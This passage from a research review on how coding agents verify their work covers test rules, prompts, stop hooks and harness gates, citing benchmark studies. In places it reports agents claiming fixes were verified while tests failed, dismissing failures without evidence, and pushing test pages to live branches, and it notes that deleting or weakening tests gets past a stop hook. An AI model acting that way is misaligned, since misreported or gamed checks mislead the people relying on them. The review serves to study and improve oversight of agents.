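A harness can also apply the fail-then-pass rule after the run to decide which patches to keep. In Cheng and colleagues' free-order condition, 18% of all patches contained a good fix, compared with 44% of patches whose own test failed on the old code and passed on the new. Applying the rule more than doubles the chance that a reviewer gets a good fix, though most of the patches that satisfy it are still wrong.

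Strict enforcement would also have discarded the 59% of good fixes that came without such a test. Often the agent had written a test but deleted it before finishing, usually because it treated the test as temporary. A harness that sends the agent back to supply the missing test would lose fewer good fixes than one that rejects the patch outright.

Asking a model whether the failure matched the bug report raised the share of good fixes only from 44% to 45%. The share was 77% with tests that also passed on the developers' fix. Most of the remaining difficulty is in writing tests that check for the right behavior.

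### What a program can verify

Some parts of the procedure need no judgement. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs, to formally check agent workflows, which are fixed series of steps, each with an instruction for the model. A model annotates every step with the conditions that must hold before and after it, and Lean checks before the run whether earlier steps supply what later ones need. Of 1,460 such conditions in 12 workflows, Lean or another program could check 1,302. The other 158 required a model's judgement, for instance on whether there was enough evidence that a fix was comprehensive.

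One faulty workflow had a step for verifying the fix, but each step started without the earlier conversation, so the model lacked a full account of what it was supposed to verify. Letting the steps share their context raised GPT-5.2's score on 50 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks from 52% to 62%, and GLM-5's from 48% to 60%. These are gains of five and six tasks, so chance could account for some of the improvement. The proof's guarantee holds only if each step does what its instruction says.

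Wang and colleagues' system checks that assumption after the run. On one Django task, GPT-5.2 treated its fix as verified while tests were still failing. The system traced the failure to the verification step and rewrote the instruction to require the relevant tests, and the next attempt succeeded. But the system could use the benchmark's test results, which a developer with a new bug wouldn't have.

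For a reproduction script, the same division would look like this:

| Condition | Can a program check it? |
|---|---|
| The script failed before the first change to the source code | Yes, from the exit code and the order of the calls |
| The script did not change between the two runs | Yes, with a content hash |
| The script passes with the fix and fails without it | Yes, by running it on both versions |
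| The first failure was the reported bug | Only partly, for example by comparing error messages |
| The expected result is what the user wants | No |

The script with "4 March 2026" as its expected result meets the first three conditions. A harness could easily catch that mistake by showing the customer the expected result before the agent edits anything, since anyone who meant 3 April would see the error at once.

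## Prompts that ask for tests or forbid them

A developer can also skip the procedures and just ask for tests in the prompt. Chen and colleagues studied the effect of such requests in a paper published in February 2026 and revised in November. Six models each attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified with an ordinary prompt, for a total of 3,000 baseline runs. Four of the models then attempted the same tasks with a prompt that either asked for new test files or forbade them, adding 2,000 runs.

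### Test files at baseline

All the runs used mini-SWE-agent, whose ordinary prompt already mentions testing. *Lita* (2025) reprints the recommended workflow, which tells the agent to write a script that reproduces the issue, run it again after the edit, and "Test edge cases to ensure your fix is robust". The harness does not enforce these steps. The baseline is therefore a mild request for tests, and the models differed in whether and how they followed it.

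Chen and colleagues recognised test files by their names, such as test_dates.py. A script called reproduce.py or a one-line check typed into the shell apparently doesn't count. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's task counts.

| Model | Tasks resolved | Wrote a test file | On resolved tasks | On unresolved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 83.6% | 84.9% | 79.7% |
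| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 62.0% | 63.6% | 57.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8% | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63.4% | 97.6% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| MiniMax M2 | 61.0% | 98.6% | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 60.0% | 88.4% | 92.3% | 82.5% |

GPT-5.2 wrote test files on only 12 of 500 tasks and still resolved more tasks than Kimi, which wrote them on almost every task. This is weak evidence of whether tests help, because the two models differ in many other ways. It is somewhat better to compare resolved and unresolved tasks within one model, and the test-writing rates for the two groups are mostly close. DeepSeek has the largest gap, at ten points. Its tests may have helped, but a run that goes wrong early may also fail before writing a test.

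### Printed values and assertions

For the date bug, an agent might create test_dates.py with this line:

`print(parse_date("03/04/2026"))`

The script prints 4 March and ends normally. If the line had asserted that the result is 3 April, the script would have failed. Chen and colleagues counted both kinds of statement in the test files of the five models that regularly wrote such files, leaving out prints of fixed text such as headings. They found 44,196 prints and 8,796 assertions, about five to one. Prints outnumbered assertions for every model, on both resolved and unresolved tasks.

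For each model, between 70% and 78% of prints showed a concrete value, such as a function's result or a field of an object. Most of the others reported an error or whether an operation had succeeded. So the models often used these files to inspect how the program behaved, and had to judge the output themselves.

A harness can't apply the fail-then-pass rule to a file of print statements, because it gets the same success code whether the parser returns March or April. The model may also accept a wrong value as plausible. But prints don't require the agent to specify the right answer in advance, which is useful early in a run, when it is still finding out what a function returns.

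More than half of each model's assertions required one exact value. Only 3.5–9.2% allowed a range or an approximate value, or checked for a particular error.

### Compliance with the changed prompts

Chen and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which had room to write more tests, to create at least one new, runnable test file. For Kimi and DeepSeek, they removed the cue to test from the ordinary prompt and forbade new test files or scripts.

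| Model | Instruction | Runs that complied | Tasks where behaviour changed as intended | Resolved, before and after | Gained / lost | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a test file | 95.6% | 93.2% | 359, 359 | 27 / 27 | −2.8 to +2.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a test file | 97.8% | 36.8% | 371, 366 | 17 / 22 | −3.4 to +1.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write none | 69.8% | 68.0% | 317, 304 | 43 / 56 | −6.4 to +1.2 |
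| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write none | 85.4% | 74.6% | 300, 291 | 48 / 57 | −5.8 to +2.2 |

Gemini's figure is only 36.8% because the model was already writing test files on 62.0% of tasks. With the new prompt, it wrote them on nearly all tasks. Kimi complied least, writing a test file in three out of ten runs despite the ban.

These rates depend on how the researchers detect a test file. An earlier version of the paper reported a change for GPT-5.2 on 64.4% of tasks instead of 93.2%. The resolved tasks and token counts are identical in both versions, so evidently the runs were the same and only the detection changed.

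Outside benchmarks, developers usually put such requests in a context file, such as AGENTS.md, which a coding agent loads at the start of a session. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that agents ran more tests, searched more and read more files when a context file was present. The survey *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) cites this as a case where more testing brought no corresponding improvement in issue resolution. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) checked 6,541 commits by agents in 268 code repositories against the context files in force at the time. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but compliance was sharply split between instructions they followed consistently and instructions they essentially never followed. A team that adds "write a test for every fix" to its context file can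 therefore check a few commits to see whether agents follow it.

### The 27 gained and 27 lost tasks

GPT-5.2's total could be unchanged because the tests had no effect. The tests could also have helped the agent solve 27 tasks and caused it to fail 27 others, for example by giving it a wrong expectation to satisfy.

Of the 466 tasks where GPT-5.2 started writing test files, 48 (10%) changed outcome, with 24 newly solved and 24 no longer solved. Of the other 34 tasks, six (18%) changed outcome. If the tests had caused most of these changes, the rate should be higher on the tasks where GPT-5.2 started writing them. When Liu and Han reran their hardest tasks with nothing altered, a median of 13% changed outcome, so randomness could account for all 54 changes.

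There could still be a smaller number of real rescues and real failures among them. One run per condition can't show this, but running each of the 54 tasks ten times with each prompt would. If tests really rescue a task, it would mostly pass with the new prompt and mostly fail without it, while a task whose result changed by luck would pass about equally often with both. This would take 1,080 runs, about as many as the original comparison for this model.

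### What the ban saved and what it may have cost

| Model | Model calls | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, asked for tests | +5.5% | +9.0% | +19.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, asked for tests | −2.8% | −3.7% | −1.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, told to write none | −35.4% | −49.0% | −43.1% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner, told to write none | −24.5% | −32.9% | −14.0% |

All the changes except Gemini's are statistically significant. Kimi saved so much because it made fewer calls and each call carried a shorter conversation.

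None of the differences in resolution is significant, but the ban could still reduce the number of tasks resolved. The interval for Kimi extends to a loss of 6.4 points, or 32 tasks, and the one for DeepSeek to 29 tasks. Together, the two models gained 91 tasks and lost 113 under the ban. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 14% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a small real loss. If the point estimates are right, Kimi's test writing used about 12.6 million input tokens for each additional task resolved, and DeepSeek's about 11.6 million.

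The DeepSeek results look worse on the 373 tasks where the model stopped writing test files, with 49 lost and 28 gained. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. However, the overall loss of nine tasks is the fairer figure, because choosing those 373 tasks by what happened in the baseline run biases the comparison. In the baseline run, DeepSeek resolved 63% of the tasks on which it wrote a test file and 40% of the rest. Part of that gap is probably luck, since some runs break down before the agent starts testing. DeepSeek should therefore do a little worse on any second attempt at tasks picked because the first run got that far. On the 54 tasks without a test file in either run, it gained 11 and lost three.

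The ban also covered scripts, not just test files, which ruled out the reproduction script that the ordinary prompt recommends. If there was a real loss, some of it could come from not having that script. The baseline runs used a different harness release and provider from the new runs, which adds to the uncertainty.

### Agents that can't run tests at all

Agents in every condition of this study could still run the project's existing tests or check a value with a line of Python in the shell. The study therefore measures what new test files add, not the value of testing in general. GPT-5.2, for example, writes almost no test files of its own, but Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *To Run or Not to Run* that it ran tests an average of twice per task in public runs of mini-SWE-agent.

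Lin and colleagues also compared agents with and without permission to run code. They gave Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 the first 100 tasks of SWE-bench Lite and the first 100 of SWE-bench Verified. In one condition, the prompt forbade running tests and project scripts, and the researchers left each project's dependencies uninstalled, so many attempts to run code would fail anyway. Across the 400 pairs of runs, the agents resolved 21 tasks only when they were allowed to run code and 16 only when they weren't, a net advantage of five tasks, or 1.25 percentage points, for running code.

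The ban cut Claude Code's token use by 56–62% and its elapsed time by about half. Codex saved much less, because test output made up only a small part of its long conversations. Claude Code sometimes ignored the ban, so Lin and colleagues blocked the test commands in the harness and repeated the Verified tasks. Claude Code then resolved 63 tasks, compared with 67 when it could run everything.

This evidence that much of the testing on these benchmarks is unnecessary is stronger than Chen and colleagues', but the samples are small. Lin and colleagues also tested whether the two conditions were equivalent to within five points, and could confirm this only for Codex on Verified. Models may also have memorized the fixes to these tasks, so running code could matter more on a private codebase.

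In another condition, the prompt allowed the agent one test run. On the Lite tasks, Codex started 1.2 test runs on average, down from 3.4 without a limit. Claude Code started 6.4, down from 9.5. OpenCode, running the much weaker Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, started 12.9, up from 10.7. A developer who needs such a limit to hold should have the harness count the runs.

Running tests may have made so little difference because agents took a passing test as evidence that a wrong fix was correct. Among tasks that an agent failed both with and without execution, Claude Code saw at least one of its chosen tests pass after an edit in 81% of the cases where it ran any. Codex did in every such case.

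Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, measured how well a model's own tests distinguish correct fixes from incorrect ones. They ran tests written by Qwen3-Coder-30B on a fixed collection of correct and incorrect fixes, and only 26.8% of the fixes that passed were correct. After they trained the model with a reward for tests that catch incorrect fixes, that figure rose to 41.7%, and the share of issues the model resolved on its first attempt rose from 31.9% to 43.0%. The training also rewarded correct fixes directly, so better tests explain at most part of the second gain. Even after training, more than half of the fixes that passed were incorrect, which helps explain why a prompt that only increases the number of tests achieves so little.

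### Naming the tests to run

An agent may also not know which tests matter. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) presents a tool that provides this information. The name stands for Test-Driven Agentic Development, after test-driven development, the practice of writing a test before the code that should pass it. The paper focuses on regressions, meaning tests that passed before the agent's change and fail after it.

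The tool parses a Python project and links tests to source code through file names, function calls and imports. It scores each link as

score = 0.7 × weight of the link type + 0.3 × confidence in the link.

Suppose one test calls the date parser directly, and an invoice test reaches it through another function. The direct link has a weight of 0.95 and a confidence of 1, which gives a score of 0.965. The indirect link has a weight of 0.70 and a confidence of 0.56, which gives 0.658, so the tool ranks it lower but can still include it. The agent receives a text file that lists the related tests for each source file, with about 20 lines of instructions to fix the bug, look up the related tests, run them and repair any failures.

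Alonso and colleagues tried three prompts on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, using a compressed version of Qwen3-Coder 30B that ran on consumer hardware. The last row of the table excludes five tasks for which the paper lists severe regressions.

| | Ordinary prompt | Test-first instructions | Test-first instructions and test map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks resolved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Patches submitted | 86 | 75 | 74 |
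| Previously passing tests that failed | 562 of 9,245 (6.08%) | 799 of 8,040 (9.94%) | 155 of 8,536 (1.82%) |
| Patches with at least one regression | 26 | 25 | 25 |
| Patches that failed every such test | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Failed tests outside the five tasks | 156 (1.8%) | 112 (1.6%) | 143 (1.7%) |

Alonso and colleagues conclude that generic test-first instructions increase regressions and that naming the relevant tests reduces them by 70%. Their totals show this, but a handful of patches on five tasks produced nearly all of the difference. On one Django task, the patch written under the test-first instructions failed all 352 tests, while the one written under the ordinary prompt failed four. On an astropy task, the ordinary prompt led to 322 failures and the test-first instructions to four. On the remaining tasks, the three prompts hardly differed, and the test-first instructions did slightly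 better.

When a patch fails every test, the most likely cause is one error that stops the program from loading, such as a typo in a file that everything imports. That mistake counts as 352 regressions if we count tests, but only as one if we count patches with any regression. By the second measure, the test map did no better than the ordinary prompt, with regressions in about 34% of patches compared with 30%.

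The agent with the test map also submitted no patch on four of the five tasks, so it avoided those regressions without producing a better fix. Alonso and colleagues suggest that it held back when the map indicated a high risk. But it submitted almost as few patches when it had only the test-first instructions and no map.

They suggest that the generic instructions might do harm because long instructions may crowd out code in the model's 32,000-token context, and because the agent may attempt more ambitious fixes. Their evidence on length is inconsistent. In one comparison, the agent resolved 31 tasks with either a 49-line or a 119-line prompt, but in another, shortening the prompt from 119 lines to 49 lowered the resolution rate from 30% to 20%.

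In a follow-up on 25 tasks with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in OpenCode, the tool raised the number of resolved tasks from six to eight, with four gained and two lost. No regressions occurred with or without the tool, so the follow-up can't confirm the main claim. Alonso and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no significance tests and that stronger models may behave differently.

### Comparing the two results

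Asking for tests did not raise the number of resolved tasks in either study. The studies appear to disagree about harm only because Alonso and colleagues counted broken tests, which a resolution rate doesn't measure. On SWE-bench Verified, a patch counts as one failure whether it breaks one working test or 352.

In the TDAD experiment, every patch that broke a test also failed to fix its issue, so the prompts changed how bad some of the failures were but not how many there were. A patch that breaks every test is also the easiest to catch, since running the project's tests once exposes it.

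The two kinds of prompt guard against different mistakes. A new test can check for the reported bug, but the agent may build its own misreading of the report into it. The project's developers wrote the tests in the map, so those tests don't contain the agent's misreading, but they usually don't detect the reported bug, or they would have caught it earlier. In the ORACLE-SWE experiments, existing tests that had to keep passing helped agents far less than a correct reproduction test did.

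A general instruction to test may well do more harm to a weak model's work than to a strong one's. *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026), which applied test-driven development to building web applications, describes such harm with Qwen3.5 as the tester. Its mistaken verdicts led the developing agent to make unnecessary repairs and used up the allowed rounds of feedback before the agent reached the real defects. Chen and colleagues asked only two strong models for more tests, so their results don't rule out such harm in weaker ones. Settling the question would require giving a strong and a weak model both kinds of prompt on all 500 tasks, several times each, and counting the patches with at least one regression.

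Neither study measures the value of a test after the fix. Cheng and colleagues report that code owners at Google strongly prefer patches that include a test for the bug, because the test gives them more confidence in the fix. Of the fixes that Google's developers wrote in 2024 for null pointer errors, a common kind of crash, 39% added or changed a test. For a team that keeps the tests, GPT-5.2's extra 20% of output tokens might be worthwhile. Such a team's prompt should ask for assertions, since a file that only prints values won't detect the bug if it returns.

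## Checks forced before the agent may finish

An instruction at the start of a run to test the work may have little influence hundreds of tool calls later. A harness can instead run code, called a stop hook, when the agent tries to finish. The hook can remind the agent to verify its work, or run the tests itself and make the agent keep working if they fail.

### How a stop hook works

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes this sequence:

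1. The model sends a message without a tool call, such as "I fixed the date parser".
2. Before ending the turn, Claude Code runs the user's hook script and passes it the agent's last message, along with some information about the session.
3. If the script has no objection, the turn ends.
4. If the script blocks the stop, it has to give a reason. Claude Code passes the reason to the model, and the loop continues.

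The simplest hook returns the same text every time, for example "Please run the test suite before finishing". The agent can ignore this, run the wrong tests or misread the result. A stricter hook runs the project's tests itself and lets the agent finish only if they pass. This also adds less overhead when the work is good, because a reminder requires at least one more model call in every run, while a passing test suite adds only its own running time.

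A strict hook is easy to get wrong. According to Anthropic's guide, a script in Claude Code blocks the agent from stopping only if it exits with code 2. Any other code lets the agent stop, even if it signals an error. Most test programs exit with code 1 when a test fails, so a hook that only runs the test command never blocks the agent. Anthropic's example for a related event, in which an agent marks a task as completed, runs `npm test` and exits with code 2 if the tests fail. But it sends the model only a message that the tests are not passing, so the agent has to run them again to learn which ones failed. It would be better to include the names of the failed tests and their error messages.

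Stop hooks run whenever the agent finishes a response, even if it has only answered a question, so the script should first check whether any files have changed. A hook can also have a second model decide whether the agent may finish, which makes it a verifier pass. Either kind of hook can log how often it intervenes. Laurenzo's audit of Claude Code counted stop-hook violations as well as reads per edit.

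### The loop limit

If one of the booking program's tests needs an internet connection that the agent doesn't have, a hook that requires every test to pass will never let the agent stop. Claude Code informs the script when the agent is already continuing because of a stop hook, and Anthropic recommends that the script let the agent stop in that case. The agent then gets one more chance to pass the tests, and may stop even if they still fail.

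Claude Code also overrides a hook that has made the agent continue eight times in a row, but the count resets whenever the agent calls a tool. The cap therefore stops an agent that only repeats that it has finished, while an agent that edits a file before each attempt could go on indefinitely. A hook meant to block more than once should keep its own count and hand the problem to the user after, say, three failures.

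*Mixture of Self-Improving Branches For Agent Harness Optimization* (2026) describes a harness that asks the agent to verify its work the first time it signals completion on a Terminal-Bench 2.0 task, then accepts the next signal unconditionally. The agent completed 50.0% of the tasks with this harness, but that score alone doesn't show how much the verification request contributed.

### LangChain's 13.7 points

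In February 2026, LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, reported that a harness with a forced final check raised its coding agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 52.8% to 66.5% (Trivedy, 2026, *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering*). That is about 12 more of the 89 tasks. The model was GPT-5.2-Codex throughout.

The team studied the records of failed runs. The most common pattern was that the agent wrote a solution, reread its own code, decided that it looked fine and stopped. LangChain made several changes in response to this and other failures:

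- A hook intercepts the agent before it exits and reminds it to verify its work against the task. It does not run any tests.
- The system prompt sets out four stages: plan, build, verify and fix. For the third, it tells the agent to run tests, read the full output and compare it with the request, not with its own code.
- At the start of a run, the harness maps the surrounding folders and looks for installed tools such as Python.
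- After a certain number of edits to the same file, the harness suggests reconsidering the approach. In some runs the agent had tried more than ten small variations of the same broken idea.
- Warnings about the remaining time push the agent to finish and start verifying.

Trivedy credits self-verification with much of the improvement, but LangChain reports no ablation (a run with one part removed), so the checklist's share of the 13.7-point gain is unknown. The team also tuned the harness on failures from the same benchmark it used for the final score, and Trivedy acknowledges that some of the gain may not carry over to other tasks. LangChain also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells LangSmith, which the team used to analyse the runs.

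The amount of reasoning also affected the score. The agent scored 53.9% when it used the highest of GPT-5.2-Codex's four reasoning levels throughout, because many runs timed out, and 63.6% at the next level down. LangChain settled on the highest level for planning and verification and the lower one for the work in between. The 9.7-point difference between the two levels is more than two thirds of the reported gain. Trivedy does not give the level used for the 52.8% baseline, but if it was the highest, most of the improvement could have come from less reasoning.

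A forced check also uses some of the agent's limited time. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found that OpenCode committed only to solutions that passed its tests, but ran out of time more often than the other two harnesses tested. Terminal-Bench 2.0 probably exaggerates this problem, since some tasks had to be given more time in version 2.1. Trivedy notes that real programming work seldom has strict time limits, so the time warnings may help little outside a benchmark.

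LangChain also tried Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 59.6%, between GPT-5.2-Codex's starting and final scores. This doesn't show whether the changes transfer to Opus, because Opus ran with an earlier version of the harness and LangChain gives no score for it without the changes. A proper test would run Opus with both the original harness and the final one.

### Eight gates compared

In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (October 2026), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues come much closer to isolating the final check. They tested eight versions of it with seven models, on about 30 tasks from each of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-bench Verified, and planned three runs per task in every condition. The first time the agent tries to stop, each version sends it one message without running any tests, then lets it stop on the next attempt.

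The table shows the average change across the seven models, in percentage points. Without a gate, the models averaged 55.1% on the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% on the others.

| What the gate tells the agent | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Reread every change | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| Run the result and read the output, marked as automated | +2.6 | −0.5 |
| The same text as a system message | +4.5 | +1.5 |
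| Double-check by running it, worded as a user's request | +4.1 | −0.3 |
| The same request, sent early if time is running out | +4.8 | +4.1 |
| The task is not complete, marked as automated | +4.0 | +5.3 |
| The task is not complete, as a user message | +2.1 | +4.1 |
| The same message, sent early if time is running out | +6.0 | +6.2 |

Asking the agent to reread its work barely helped, which fits the failure pattern LangChain had found. The biggest gain came from telling the agent that "an automated verification pass" had found the task incomplete, though no such pass had taken place. The harness sends this message to every agent that tries to stop, so the claim that the task is incomplete is false whenever the work is already right.

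On Terminal-Bench, the agents typically worked for another 12 to 19 steps after receiving the false message as a user message, compared with 4 to 6 after a request to reread, and they changed files in 86–96% of the runs. The rejection gates raised the cost by 60–76% on Terminal-Bench and 48–56% on SWE-bench Verified.

The early versions also send their message once 80% of the time limit has passed. A gate that waits for the agent to stop has no effect if the run ends before then. With Kimi-K2.7-Code, only about half of the Terminal-Bench runs reached the two ordinary user-message gates, and presumably many of the others ran out of time.

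Results for individual models vary widely. The early rejection raised DeepSeek V4-Pro's score on Terminal-Bench by 17.9 points but did not raise GLM-5.2's or Kimi's. Six of the eight gates lowered Kimi's score on that benchmark. DeepSeek V4-Flash lost 10.7 points with the automated instruction to run and check, but gained 1.2 when the same text was sent as a system message. Some of this variation is chance, because each figure comes from fewer than 100 runs, so a single run shifts it by more than a point. The averages are more reliable, though differences of a point or two between gates mean little.

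Zhang and colleagues also put nearly the same request to double-check in the user's initial message. The average rose 1.2 points on Terminal-Bench and fell 1.1 on SWE-bench Verified, compared with a rise of 4.1 and a fall of 0.3 when the request came at the end. Waiting until the end may therefore help somewhat on Terminal-Bench. But an instruction in the system prompt did about as well overall, with gains of 3.3 and 3.9 points, and hardly changed the cost.

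Two of their cases show how a gate can help or hurt. In one task, the agent had to write a search pattern that finds dates in a log. After an early rejection, MiniMax-M2.5 discovered that its pattern missed dates that came before the network address in a line, and fixed it. On a task about publishing a website from a code repository, Kimi responded to an early request to recheck by pushing test pages to the live branches and leaving them there, and the run failed. An agent that has to check a finished result should work on a copy, or the harness should restore the original state afterwards.

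Zhang and colleagues advise against making agents recheck their own work at the end, and prefer a separate reviewing agent. Their evidence supports this advice for the expensive gates. The case against the early request to double-check is less clear, since that request raised scores by over 4 points on both benchmarks and increased the cost by only 13–20%.

Researchers who switch off a final check also have to make sure that every part of it is off. *Mingbird* (2026) presents a harness for small models with a six-part finish gate, which includes a test run if the folder contains a test file. One of the two levels of its ablation switch turns off four of the parts, but the harness still reminds the agent of its to-do list and shows it the task again. A comparison that uses this level measures only part of the gate's effect.

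### Letting the harness run the check

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied stricter checks in *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents*. They started from Terminus-2, a harness that already prompts the agent to confirm when it first declares a task complete. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash they added four checks, each of which can stop the agent from finishing at most once per run. They developed the checks on Terminal-Bench Hard, a separate set of 100 tasks, and ran every task four times.

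| Harness | Terminal-Bench Hard | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminus-2 | 56.75% | 72.19% |
| + The harness runs a verification command that the agent supplies | 57.75% | 77.81% |
| + If the task names a command, the agent must have run it | 56.75% | 77.81% |
| + The harness runs the verification command at the second declaration | 57.50% | 79.49% |
| + The agent must confirm what it read from a source by a second method | 64.00% | 75.28% |

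The first check requires the agent to name a command and the exit code it expects, which the harness compares with the real one. The score rose by 5.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but by only 1.0 on the tasks used for development. The last check had opposite effects on the two benchmarks. Wang, Shi and colleagues caution that the steps do not isolate the effect of each check. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, they also reran the last version completely, but for the middle three versions they reran only the runs lost to one kind of timeout, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.

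With all four checks, GPT-6-sol scored 2.5 points higher than with plain Terminus-2 on Terminal-Bench Hard but 2.8 points lower on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so the checks were evidently not a general improvement. When the researchers adapted the harness to GPT-6-sol itself, they made different changes, one of which shows the agent evidence of its earlier work when it claims to be done.

A check of this kind catches only the errors that the agent's command tests for. If the agent supplies a script that only prints the parsed date, the harness will accept the result even if the date is wrong.

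### What agents do with a failed check

A check helps only if the agent acts on a bad result. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reviewed 45 tasks that Kimi K3 failed on Terminal-Bench 4 and concluded that the agent mainly lacked a reliable way to verify that a task was complete. In three cases, the agent found a discrepancy but attributed it to something else, such as a defect in its own test, and the benchmark's tests later failed on that same point.

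Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FEATUREARC*, measured this behaviour on a larger scale in October. Their benchmark has 73 tasks with 263 stages in total. In each task, an agent builds a software feature in successive stages without learning whether earlier stages passed the hidden tests. Ten agents attempted the benchmark, for a total of 2,630 stages. Three models labelled the records, and a human reviewer agreed with most of the labels in a blind sample. Counts marked "about" are calculated from the published percentages.

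| Result of the agent's last test | Stages | New behaviour passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | About 1,941 (73.8%) | 52.7% |
| Failed | 367 (14.0%) | 45.2% |
| No test run, or no clear result | About 322 (12.2%) | About 43% |

In 321 of the 367 stages that ended on a failed test, the agent blamed the failure on something unrelated or on an existing fault. It had run the same test on the starting code in only 23 of those 321 stages. In the other 298, or 11% of all stages, it dismissed the failure without this evidence. Agents weren't always wrong to dismiss a failure, since nearly half of the stages with a failed last test met the new requirements, but they could have checked by running the test once on the starting code.

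A passing test was also weak evidence that a stage was correct. Stages that ended with a passing test were correct only slightly more often than the overall average of 50.4%. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest agent in the study, succeeded 68.6% of the time after a passed test and 68.1% after a failed one.

Based on these figures, a strict stop hook that relied on the agent's own tests would have let through about 70% of the stages that failed the hidden tests, because those stages had ended on a passing test. It could have caught only the roughly 15% that ended on a failed test and, if it required a test run, the roughly 14% with no clear result.

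A reminder to compare the work with the request might catch some of the remaining failures. Wang, Wu and colleagues examined 60 stages in which the agent's tests covered every requirement and passed, but the hidden tests failed. None of these stages followed an earlier failure. In 34 of them, the specifications given to the agent explicitly stated the first expectation that the code failed to meet.

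A hook can sort many of the dismissed failures into old and new by itself. The harness runs the project's tests before the agent starts and records which ones fail. When the agent tries to stop, the hook runs them again and blocks only on tests that passed at the start and fail now. The agent can't dismiss a new failure as an old one, and the test that needs an internet connection, which fails both times, no longer traps it in a loop. Tests that the agent wrote for the new feature have no earlier result. The hook could require those to pass as well, but it should then show the user any that the agent deleted or weakened, because deleting or weakening a test is the easiest way to get past the hook.

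## Instructions to investigate and plan first, across model generations

Telling an agent to investigate and plan first takes only a sentence in the prompt, without the code a stop hook needs. Model companies publish guides to writing these instructions, and their advice has changed. In April 2025, OpenAI told developers to ask GPT-4.1 for more planning. By the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both recommending prompts that keep newer models from planning, exploring or testing too much.

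### Three forms of the instruction

The simplest instruction tells the agent to read before it answers or edits. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, has a block that begins "Never speculate about code you have not opened." If the user mentions a file, the agent "MUST read the file before answering". This instruction covers cases that a read gate can't. For example, an agent asked whether the date parser accepts two-digit years can guess without calling any tool, so there is no call for the harness to refuse.

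The block makes an exception if the agent is "certain of the correct answer". This avoids some unnecessary reads, but an agent that recalls dates.py incorrectly may also be certain.

Other instructions call for a plan. The Decoder's *OpenAI publishes prompting guide for GPT-5.1* quotes the instruction "You MUST plan extensively before each function call" (a function call is a tool call). For the date bug, the agent might plan to find the parser, check whether a settings file overrides the format, and only then edit. Writing the plan down exposes the agent's assumptions, but the agent can write a plausible plan without opening any files.

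In plan-then-verify, the agent lists the questions that would expose an error in its work and answers each one separately. After fixing the parser, it might ask:

- What does the parser now return for 03/04/2026?
- Which other functions call it?
- Do invoices for American customers still put the month first?

The agent can answer all three by running or reading something. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* applies a similar idea to progress reports: "Before reporting progress, audit each claim against a tool result from this session." Anthropic found that this nearly eliminated made-up reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them, but gives no figures.

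### Chain-of-Verification and checking from memory

Plan-then-verify goes back to a method for answering factual questions without tools. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. It has four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that would check the facts in the draft.
3. It answers those questions.
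4. It writes a final answer that takes the new answers into account.

If someone asks for politicians born in New York, for example, a model may include Hillary Clinton, who was born in Chicago. If it is then asked separately where Clinton was born, it may answer correctly and remove her from the list. In one version of the method, the model answers each question in a fresh call that leaves out the draft, so it can't copy the draft's mistake.

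On one set of list questions, the best version raised the share of names that were correct from 17% to 36% with Llama 65B, an early open model. The average list went from 0.59 correct and 2.95 wrong names to 0.38 correct and 0.68 wrong, so the method worked by deleting names, including some correct ones.

The method could work without new evidence because the model was more accurate on individual questions than in its lists, answering about 70% of the verification questions correctly. A coding agent usually lacks this advantage, because a private dates.py was not in its training data. If it answers its own questions about the file without opening it, it may only add more guesses.

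Later research found that models often can't correct their reasoning just by looking at it again. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to review its answers to school mathematics problems. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after a second. Accuracy improved only when the researchers used the correct answers to decide when GPT-4 should stop revising. A survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, likewise found that self-correction works well when reliable feedback comes from outside the model, such as the result of running code.

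Those findings are about older models, and developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, that model "catches and fixes its own mistakes well without prompting". With more reasoning, an agent can catch a contradiction or an arithmetic error, but it still has to check dates.py to find out what a colleague changed there this morning. So for agents, the useful part of Chain-of-Verification is the list of questions, provided the agent uses tools to answer them.

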